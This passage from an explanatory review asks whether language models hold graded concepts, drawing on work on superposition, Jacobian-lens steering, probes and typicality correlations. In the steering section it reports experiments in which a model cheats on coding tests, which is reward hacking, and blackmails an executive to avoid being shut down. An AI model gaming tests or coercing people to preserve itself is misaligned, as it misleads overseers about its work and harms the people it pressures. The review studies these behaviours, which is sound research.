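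It is less clear that the missing gradient makes models worse. Much of it corresponds to score changes that no small change to the hidden state could produce, so the earlier layers couldn't have used it. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) reduced only the gradient passed back from the output layer, leaving the layer and its own updates unchanged. Reducing it further made small models worse, but Murugan concludes that this doesn't show the usual loss of gradient to be harmful. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a second route for predictions and gradients that eases both kinds of bottleneck, so developers worried about the output layer can change it.

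### Low rank over longer stretches of text

The bottleneck applies to one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) asked whether something similar holds for longer continuations. Each row of their table represents a prompt and lists the model's scores for possible next tokens after each of many continuations. A row therefore records how the model would continue that prompt in many different ways.

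These tables were approximately low-rank across a wide range of models. Their singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern, fell as a power of their position when sorted from largest to smallest, with an exponent of about 0.54 for OLMo-7b. With an exponent above 0.5, the rank needed for a given accuracy levels off as the table grows. An untrained OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.37, so the structure comes from training. It is not a consequence of the single-token bottleneck.

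Golowich and colleagues also used the pattern to generate text. They approximated a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts, and generated a continuation by querying the model only on those prompts. Over fifteen tokens, the output was closer to the model's real behaviour than the output of an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

Rank measures how many things can vary independently, not how finely each one varies, so low rank is not the flattening that critics have in mind. If a table lists a room's hourly temperature in both Celsius and kelvin, the second column adds very little information, but both columns can record the temperature to any number of decimal places. A low-rank model could represent how typical each bird is just as finely. It would have trouble only if people's judgments varied in more independent ways than its rank allows. The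 weights in Golowich and colleagues' sums are also graded.

### Texts that are hard to write in order

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but they may take too long to compute. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) points out that the computation standard models do per token grows only polynomially with the length of the text, so they can't match a distribution whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that.

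In the clearest example, a program picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and writes the product followed by the two primes. With small numbers, it might pick 101 and 113 and write "The prime factors of 11413 are 101 and 113". This is easy for the program because it starts with the primes. A model that generates the sentence from left to right has to write the product first and then find its factors, and no one knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer for numbers hundreds of digits long. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, then for long enough texts the output of any efficient next-token model is almost completely different from the program's, with a statistical distance of at least 0.99 out of a possible 1.

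*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the example. Its limits apply to any efficient procedure that samples each token from the preceding text, whatever its architecture or training, even if it never computes explicit probabilities. Building on earlier work in cryptography, the paper shows that such a procedure exists exactly when the next token looks about as unpredictable to an efficient observer as it really is. The factors of 11413 are completely determined once the product is written, but for large numbers the factors look random to anyone without enough computing power, which is why the model fails. If the generator may insert tokens anywhere, the difficulty disappears, because it can write the factors first and then put the product in front of them.

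*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes the distributions that avoid the problem. It shows how to turn any efficient compression scheme that preserves alphabetical order into an efficient next-token model that predicts about as well as the scheme compresses. The method relies on sorting all texts alphabetically. Texts that begin with "robins" are then next to each other, so their total probability is the difference between two running totals. Dividing such differences gives next-token probabilities.

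Conditions on a whole text cause a similar problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) assumes the standard conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. It proves under this assumption that, for some efficient model and some easily checked condition, no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the texts that meet the condition. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) adds that finding a model's most probable complete text can be hard even when each step is easy.

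### Do these limits affect graded concepts?

None of them applies to graded concepts in particular, and most apply to them only weakly. A model that rates birds on Rosch's seven-point scale needs just seven numbers in its hidden state to put any desired probabilities on the tokens "1" to "7". Six set the ratios among the digits, and one pushes all other tokens down. But if training placed the seven digits evenly along a straight line, the score of "4" would be the average of the scores of "1" and "7", so "4" could never be the single most probable rating. Such a model would predict poorly wherever people write a 4, though, so training would tend to move the digits off the line.

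Chang and McCallum also ran a test that comes close to measuring typicality. They used ProtoQA, a set of questions with many acceptable answers, which records the share of people who gave each answer. When asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43% said they shower and 30% mentioned breakfast. If the output layer flattened such shares, removing the bottleneck should help a good deal. Among GPT-2 Medium's ten most frequent answers, 45.0% matched human answers with the ordinary output layer and 45.4% with the improved mixture, a difference within the margin of error. On a stricter score that stops at the first wrong answer, the figures were 18.3% and 19.7%.

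The results of Zucchet and colleagues give more reason for caution about prompting a model to name a bird and reading typicality off the next-token probabilities. This method relies on a broad distribution, the kind that models learn least accurately. Asking the model to rate each bird in turn relies on much narrower distributions, so the two methods could disagree even if the model represents typicality well.

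The computational limits are less relevant here, since rating a penguin is nothing like factoring a large number. Arnon and colleagues prove that a generator with no private memory can approximate one with k bits of it, using resources that grow as 2ᵏ. A generator that chooses a seven-point rating and stores it from token to token without writing it down needs 3 bits, so the factor is only 8, along with some overhead that depends on the length of the text and the accuracy required.

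## Superposition: how one vector holds many features at different strengths

The output layer can express a graded rating, but premise 2, that a model holds no weighted concepts, is about the computation before that layer. The main reply is that every hidden state carries many features at once, each at its own strength, because the model stores them in superposition.

This reply is about the hidden state, though people often mistakenly word it as "the parameters are in superposition". Training fixes the parameters, so they are the same whether the text is about robins or penguins. The hidden state differs between the two texts, so any difference in strength has to be there. Some researchers do try to split the parameters into simpler parts that each perform a piece of the network's computation. They are studying how the network computes, which is a separate question from how strongly a particular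 hidden state represents wings.

Some papers on language models also use "superposition" to describe a soft token, whose weights represent uncertainty about which word comes next. Others use it for a model that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on one. Features in superposition needn't be competing alternatives like these. The hidden state at "penguin" can represent being a bird, being black and white, and living in the Antarctic, all of which are true of the same animal.

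### Direction and length

The reply depends on an idea about how hidden states are built, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, each feature has a fixed direction in the space of hidden states, and a hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list with as many numbers as the hidden state, and xᵢ is the feature's strength. If the direction for "feathers" is (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 0.5 adds (0.3, 0.4) to the hidden state and a strength of 1 adds (0.6, 0.8). The direction of the added vector identifies the feature, and its length gives the strength.

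In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduces the hypothesis to two properties. "Composition as addition" means that the vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a more intense feature is represented by a longer vector in the same direction. If intensity as scaling holds for the features that make up concepts, premise 2 is false.

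Not every version of the linear representation hypothesis says that a vector encodes a feature's strength. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. One common definition covers only yes-or-no attributes and requires that moving the hidden state along a direction make the attribute more likely without changing unrelated attributes. Any positive multiple of the direction also meets this requirement. Xiong (2026) points out in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that a direction defined this way encodes the attribute but not its strength. A model could meet the definition and still treat all feathered animals alike.

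Xiong brings degrees back in with a soft threshold. Take the dot product of an object's vector v with the attribute's direction d (the same calculation that gives a token its score). The degree to which the object has the attribute is then

σ(α(v · d − τ)), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The threshold τ sets where the borderline region lies, and α sets how steeply the degree rises there. Suppose τ is 0.5 and α is 10, and the dot products with "has feathers" are 1.5 for a robin, 1.1 for a penguin and 0.4 for a bat. The degrees are then above 0.99 for both birds and 0.27 for the bat. This is close to Hampton's threshold model, with the dot product as the measure of similarity.

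The formula shows that hidden states could hold both typicality and degree of membership. It isn't evidence that they do, because the researcher chooses α, and Xiong's reference data are yes-or-no labels generated by another language model, GPT-4o.

### More features than dimensions

If all the directions had to be at right angles, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 features. Large models seem to represent far more. Olah reports that Anthropic extracted 13 million features from one model with a sparse autoencoder, and he suspects that there are at least a hundred times as many. The 13 million included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops there.

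Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can exceed the limit, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial data in which each of n features is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n strengths into a vector of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

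- squeezing: h = Wx
- reconstructing: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds one direction per feature. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant b, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an "importance" that the researchers assign. (Importance here is the cost of getting a feature wrong, which is unrelated to how much the feature counts within a concept.)

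When S is zero, every feature is always active. A network with five features and two dimensions then stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without ReLU, it never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rare they are.

This happens because storing another feature improves the reconstruction but also causes interference if the features' directions aren't at right angles. One active feature then makes others look slightly active or slightly negative. ReLU removes the negative interference, and a slightly negative b removes small amounts of positive interference. Both work best when only one feature is active, so it helps if features are rarely active. If each of five features is independently active 5% of the time, none is active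 in 77% of cases, exactly one in 20%, and two or more in 2%.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Still, transformer layers also read hidden states by taking dot products and then applying a function that, like ReLU, suppresses negative results.

### Three features in two dimensions

A smaller example shows how superposition affects a feature's strength. The best way to arrange three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is as an equilateral triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are "wings" at (1, 0), "song" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "swimming" at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, and the constant b is zero in this example.

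If a text evokes wings at a strength of 0.8 and nothing else, the hidden state is (0.8, 0). Its dot products with the feature directions are 0.8 for wings, −0.4 for song and −0.4 for swimming. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the original strengths of 0.8, 0 and 0.

If we now add song at 0.3, the hidden state becomes (0.65, 0.26), and the dot products are 0.65, −0.1 and −0.55. The value for wings has fallen from 0.8 to 0.65, and song no longer has a positive value.

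| Strengths of wings, song, swimming | Hidden state | Strengths read back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0 | (0.65, 0.26) | 0.65, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | (0.65, 0.26) | 0.65, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | (0.4, 0.69) | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition can therefore preserve or lose the strengths of features, depending on how many can be active at once. If at most two can be active, only one set of strengths gives (0.65, 0.26). The 0.26 has to come from song at 0.3, which also takes 0.15 off the first number, so wings must be at 0.8. A more elaborate decoder could recover these strengths, although a single dot product followed by ReLU can't. If all three features can be active, no decoder can tell which strengths produced the hidden state, because 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give the same one as 0.8, 0.3 and 0.

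Real models have many more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/64, positive or negative. A feature at 0.8 then shifts the reading of another feature by about 0.01, and twenty-five such features shift it by about 0.06, since their effects partly cancel. This error wouldn't make a robin at 0.9 look like a penguin at 0.5, but it could hide the difference between a robin and a dove. However, training doesn't place directions at random. Similar birds may well have similar directions, so the errors could be larger where fine distinctions matter.

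### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for weighted combinations of concepts in full-size models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

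To find the directions, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the hidden state at one layer and position changes the final-layer hidden states at that position and later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records these rates of change. They average the Jacobian over positions and a thousand stretches of text to remove effects specific to one context, then multiply the output matrix by this average. Each row of the product is the lens vector for one token. The dot products of a hidden state with the lens vectors rank the vocabulary by how strongly the model tends to output each token.

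For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so many different sums of them can add up to the same hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for the best approximation that uses only a few lens vectors and no negative amounts:

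h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_kv_k, with every c at least 0 and k usually no more than 25

They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The formula expresses the linear representation hypothesis, with words as the features and the c's as their strengths. This seems to be exactly what a model lacks according to premise 2.

The J-space is small. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active beyond what chance would produce, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all the words appeared within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model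 represents the shared category through the words that belong to it.

Such a list is not a reliable ranking of animals by typicality, because it can include words that are only associated with the input. After the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A submarine is associated with sharks but is not an animal.

### Changing the strengths

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these strengths. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the hidden state contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

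These interventions work even though most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. Across many concepts, the J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the model's full concept vector. In a task where the model thought of an item and then named it, swapping only that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

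Later layers also respond to how much of a vector is present. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, exchanges at ordinary strength gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and exchanges at double strength gave it in 101. Failures were most common when the original concept had been only weakly present. The outcome of each trial was a single top answer, so the results show that strength affects which concept determines that answer, but leave open whether the model can use strength to distinguish a good example from a mediocre one.

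Of the four senses of conceptual weight, salience in context is closest to the strengths in the J-space, which rise when the text or instructions bring up a concept. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the contents as a loose collection, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active with nothing to show how they relate. High values for "bird" and "wings" could mean that wings are important to the concept of a bird, or only that the passage mentions both. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names, although the paper describes extensions to longer phrases.

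Some graded quantities appear in the J-space only when a task requires them. One example, which Alexander used, is the model's running count of the characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, no number words appeared in the lens, and an intervention that changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model could likewise represent how typical a penguin is without any word for that typicality being active in the J-space. The absence of a weight from the J-space is therefore weak evidence for premise 2.

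### Mixed inputs that turn all-or-nothing

In one of the paper's experiments, a model does flatten differences of degree, well before it chooses a token. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and replaced the name of the country with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied each mixture from all of one country to all of the other.

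In the early layers, the hidden state moved from one country towards the other roughly in step with the proportions in the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at some threshold. When the mixture was evenly balanced, the hidden states for some sentences were close to one country and some were close to the other, with few in between. The J-space part of the hidden state switched slightly earlier and more sharply than the rest.

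This loses information about proportions, which would be a serious problem for the reply to premise 2 if models lost all degrees in this way. There are two reasons to doubt that they do. First, a mixture of France and China resembles uncertainty more than typicality. Nothing is 60% France and 40% China, so settling on one country is a sensible way to treat an ambiguous input, much as a reader of "crane" settles on the bird or the machine. Second, ordinary text never contains a blended embedding.

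The J-space can also hold more than one concept at a time. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying an unrelated sentence, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as they would if the two were independent. But a concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared at the same token.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

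The Jacobian lens gives every token one direction, and the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis gives every feature one direction, but some concepts don't fit this pattern. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. To find such shapes, they trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped features with similar directions, and examined what each group reconstructed together. They then moved hidden states around the circle while models did modular addition (where counting on from Sunday leads back to Monday), and the answers changed as predicted.

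A shape in several dimensions might only be several simpler features added together. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's summary of this work, gives the example of a hidden state for "three" that contains the number 3 along one direction plus a separate representation of the word's meaning. Engels and colleagues don't count this kind of combination as a multi-dimensional feature because it splits into independent parts. A circle can't be separated this way because a point's position along one axis restricts its position along the other.

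The circle shows why measuring a hidden state along only one direction can mislead. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A hidden state with Wednesday at full strength then has a dot product of 0.62 with the Tuesday direction, and so does a hidden state with Tuesday at a strength of 0.62. The dot product with the Tuesday direction alone can't distinguish the two states.

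Olah's account allows for such features, because features can add together and scale with intensity without being one-dimensional. Each point on the circle can have its own ray from zero. The angle gives the day, with midnight on Tuesday perhaps falling between Tuesday and Wednesday, and the length gives the intensity. One feature can therefore represent two quantities that vary by degree. A hidden state could represent how hot the weather is by its position on a curve, and how strongly the passage evokes temperature by the vector's length. If typicality works like heat, measuring the length of a "bird" vector would measure salience and miss typicality.

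In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such curves and surfaces, called manifolds, for several graded quantities in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a temperature or an age, and plotted the hidden states, which lay close together for similar values. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. When the researchers gradually moved hidden states from the average for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the next-token probabilities changed smoothly. The model's descriptions of temperature also changed smoothly as its hidden states moved.

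Here, unlike in the experiment with mixed countries, intermediate values affected the output, so a network needn't round every in-between state to the nearest word. The contrast doesn't prove that models treat quantities and identities differently, because the two studies used different models, and Bhalla and colleagues altered hidden states while Gurnee and colleagues altered input embeddings.

Bhalla and colleagues propose that a hidden state is a sum of points, each on its own manifold, and that a feature with one direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) calls a similar picture the "weak linear representation hypothesis". This revision gives Premise 2 little support, because a position on a curve can vary as finely as a length can. It does more to make the degrees harder to measure.

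Sparse autoencoders tend to split a manifold into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found features that respond to a limited stretch of a curve and are inactive elsewhere. A feature for mild weather, for example, would be strongest at mild temperatures and weaker at both hotter and colder ones, so its strength wouldn't measure temperature. Changing one such feature on its own can also push the hidden state off the curve. The weights of Drexler's "weighted semantic components" may therefore not measure degrees of any concept people would name, and researchers need to test whether they follow human typicality. The 13 million features may also include many that cover different parts of the same curves.

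*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) groups the hidden states of nine models into clusters instead of using directions, and gives each token a membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster. These numbers measure how close a token lies to a cluster that an algorithm found, so they differ from Hampton's degrees of membership despite the resemblance. A low total across clusters can mean noise or uncertainty, and typically only about 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster. The method also rescales every hidden state to the same length before clustering, which would remove information about strength if a model represents strength as length.

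## Whether internal values vary by degree, and whether they match human judgments

A hidden state can represent many features at many strengths, but a trained model might not use this capacity. It could represent "bird" only at full strength or not at all, or at strengths that vary for reasons unrelated to birds. To test this, researchers have compared trained models' internal values with human ratings of sentences, words, emotions and category members.

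### Internal values that follow human ratings

One scale that models seem to represent is the strength of a grammatical preference. English speakers can say "She gave the boy the book" or "She gave the book to the boy", and their preference depends on the verb and the phrases that follow it. Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, used 5,000 such pairs, for which people had marked their preference on a slider. They sorted the preferred versions into five groups, from the 10% with the strongest preference to the 10% with almost none, and recorded the hidden states of Pythia-1.4B.

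Energy distance measured how far apart the two constructions lay in each group. Its square is twice the average distance between sentences in different constructions, minus the average distance within each construction. If sentences in different constructions are 1.2 apart on average and sentences in the same construction are 1.0 apart, the squared energy distance is 2.4 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.4. At nearly every layer, the energy distance was largest in the group with the strongest preferences and fell with each weaker group. A second measure gave the same order, and the pattern held in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

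The hidden states therefore separate clear examples of the two constructions more widely than borderline ones. But the groups also differ in vocabulary. Sentences that strongly favour the first construction often have a pronoun, as in "Maria asked him some questions", while verbs such as "donate" favour the second. Part of the extra distance could come from those words rather than from a graded representation of how well a sentence suits its construction.

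Concreteness is a simpler scale, on which people rate "banana" as very concrete and "justice" as very abstract, with many words in between. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) describes linear probes trained on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. A linear probe is a simple model that learns to predict a property from a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. The probes easily separated very concrete words from very abstract ones, even in early layers.

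A yes-or-no feature would be enough to separate concrete words from abstract ones, so finer comparisons are more informative. The probes did best in the middle of the scale, less well among concrete words and worst among abstract ones. A single yes-or-no feature could help with only one of these comparisons, but several that switch on at different points could together imitate a scale.

*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) predicts concreteness ratings instead of sorting words into classes. For each layer of four models, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Such a network could build a smooth scale out of on-off features, so good predictions wouldn't prove that the language model had a scale of its own. The paper's finding that four model families represent concreteness along a consistent direction is stronger evidence.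 The direction also distinguishes literal from figurative uses of the same noun, as in a bridge over a river and a bridge between cultures. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports directions that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical events, and relates them to human judgments of plausibility.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of intensity. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states across the stories about it and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector. The dot product of a hidden state with that vector measures how strongly the emotion is present.

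They then changed only one number in a message, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking for back pain, and the emotion values changed with it. One comparison used doses of 1,000 mg, which is safe, and 8,000 mg, which can kill. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the value for "terrified" was much higher for the larger dose. The two messages differ by one digit, so the value must depend on what the dose means for the person taking it.

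Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the main axis of variation among the vectors also correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81), and the second axis with ratings of arousal (0.66). Of the four senses of conceptual weight, the emotion values come closest to salience in context. A high value for "terrified" could mean that the situation is extremely frightening, or only that it is clearly frightening. Raising the dose doesn't distinguish between these readings, because it makes the situation both more frightening and more clearly frightening.

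### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can detect information in a model's internal values even if the model never uses that information to produce its output.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on a model's final layer to predict the right answer, using only trials in which the model had given a wrong one. In the hardest version of one task, the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The right answer was present in the hidden state one step before the model produced a wrong one.

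The same gap appears with categories. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that link a concept to a broader one, such as "robin" to "bird". These directions recovered the broader concept with roughly 0.5 to 0.9 accuracy across four models. When they were used to change which word a model predicted, the score was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings. For Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

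Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related problem with probes for truthfulness. They compared the probe's direction with features from a sparse autoencoder. The features closest to that direction were not necessarily the ones that changed the model's behaviour when the researchers altered them.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the positions that showed objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from those positions, but replacing the hidden states no longer affected the answer. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a degree is absent.

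### Changing a value by degrees

A better test of whether a model uses an internal value is to change that value by controlled amounts and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Researchers usually do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the hidden state.

The effect is easiest to interpret when the model's answer is a quantity. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) uses regression to find directions that predict numbers such as a person's year of birth. When the researchers moved a hidden state along one of these directions, the year the model gave shifted correspondingly in every model they examined. Moving the hidden state also had large side effects on other numbers, so some of the directions may represent numerical size in general rather than birth years in particular.

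Sofroniew and colleagues scaled their emotion vectors in a similar way. In one experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. They measured how often the model cheated, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the hidden state's typical length. As the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

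But strengthening a feature doesn't always make a behaviour more common. In another test, the model could blackmail an executive to stop him from shutting it down. Adding the "angry" vector raised the rate of blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At high strengths, the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair to threaten him.

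Softmax alone produces smooth curves like these. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability that a concept appears in the output follows an S-shape as steering gets stronger. Suppose each unit of steering adds 2 to the score of one token, and the only other token has a score of 0. If the first token's score starts at −2, its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.50 after one unit of steering and to 0.88 after two. This would happen even if the feature were always fully on or fully off in ordinary text. A smooth response therefore shows that later layers can accept intermediate values, but it doesn't show that the model produces them in ordinary text.

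The best evidence combines natural variation in an internal value with an intervention on that same value. Sofroniew and colleagues did both. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and calculated a preference score for each activity, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Activities that evoked more of the "blissful" vector had higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that evoked more of the "hostile" vector had lower ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector then raised scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

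*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) concerns how readily people strengthen a word's meaning. They usually take "some" to mean "not all", but less often take "big" to mean "not enormous". The researchers moved hidden states along one direction, using five grades of strength for different sentences, and compared the results with using the same strength throughout. Because they chose the strengths, the experiment can show how a model responds to degrees, but not whether it assigns similar degrees on its own.

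The amounts also have to be realistic. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that its steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824, while four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, while three comparison vectors had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A researcher who had tried only the intended vector in the Qwen model would have wrongly concluded that its direction was special.

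### Typicality in more than forty models

None of these experiments involved typicality, the kind of degree that psychologists have studied most. Shani and colleagues made the main comparison between models and human typicality ratings. It covers 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from three classic data sets, and models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers first asked whether the models group items as people do. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance match. They report an average of about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. But an appendix that lists the input embedding scores separately for each data set has none as high as 0.3, which is hard to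 reconcile with an average of 0.45. Both sets of figures are above chance for most models.

For typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then computed the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, which compares only the order of the items. These are some of the results for input embeddings:

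| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CLIP text model | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

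Most models that write from left to right, such as Llama and Gemma, had correlations below 0.2 with human ratings. Disagreement among people can't explain correlations this low, since even the two sets of human bird ratings, one by Rosch and one by Uyeda and Mandler, correlated at 0.71.

In their main text, Shani and colleagues highlight BERT's score of 0.38, but that score comes from a set of only 48 items, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. BERT's scores are lower on the larger sets, and at the layer where BERT separates categories best, they fall to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03.

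Shani and colleagues explain the low typicality correlations by proposing that models compress too aggressively. To test this, they score a set of clusters by adding its complexity (the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is) to its distortion (the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster). Clusters derived from the models had lower totals than human categories, which counts as more efficient. But the model clusters were made with k-means, which works by making distortion small, so they should score well whatever the vectors represent. The scores also had no significant relation to performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These problems affect the explanation but not the low correlations themselves, which were measured separately.

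### What cosine similarity can miss

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can hide a degree that the model represents perfectly well. Suppose that the third number in each vector is exactly how typical a bird is, and that the first two record other things, such as size and habitat:

- robin: (1, 3, 0.9)
- penguin: (3, 1, 0.3)
- the word "bird": (3, 1, 1)

The third number is correctly higher for the robin than for the penguin. But the cosine similarity with "bird" is 0.63 for the robin and 0.98 for the penguin, because the first two numbers are larger than the third, and those for "bird" happen to match the penguin's. A linear probe could learn to use the third number and ignore the others. Shani and colleagues didn't train one, so their results show only that typicality doesn't dominate the vectors' overall similarity, and the vectors may still encode it.

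The choice of vectors matters too. Input embeddings haven't passed through any layer, so they aren't the hidden states that premise 2 is about. Many words also have no embedding of their own. Llama's tokenizer splits each item into 2.19 tokens on average, and the researchers averaged the tokens' embeddings. If a tokenizer split "penguin" into "pen" and "guin", half of its vector would come from a token that also appears in text about writing. Shani and colleagues found no relation between the number of tokens and their results, but early layers do much of the combining of these tokens, and an average of input embeddings leaves that step out.

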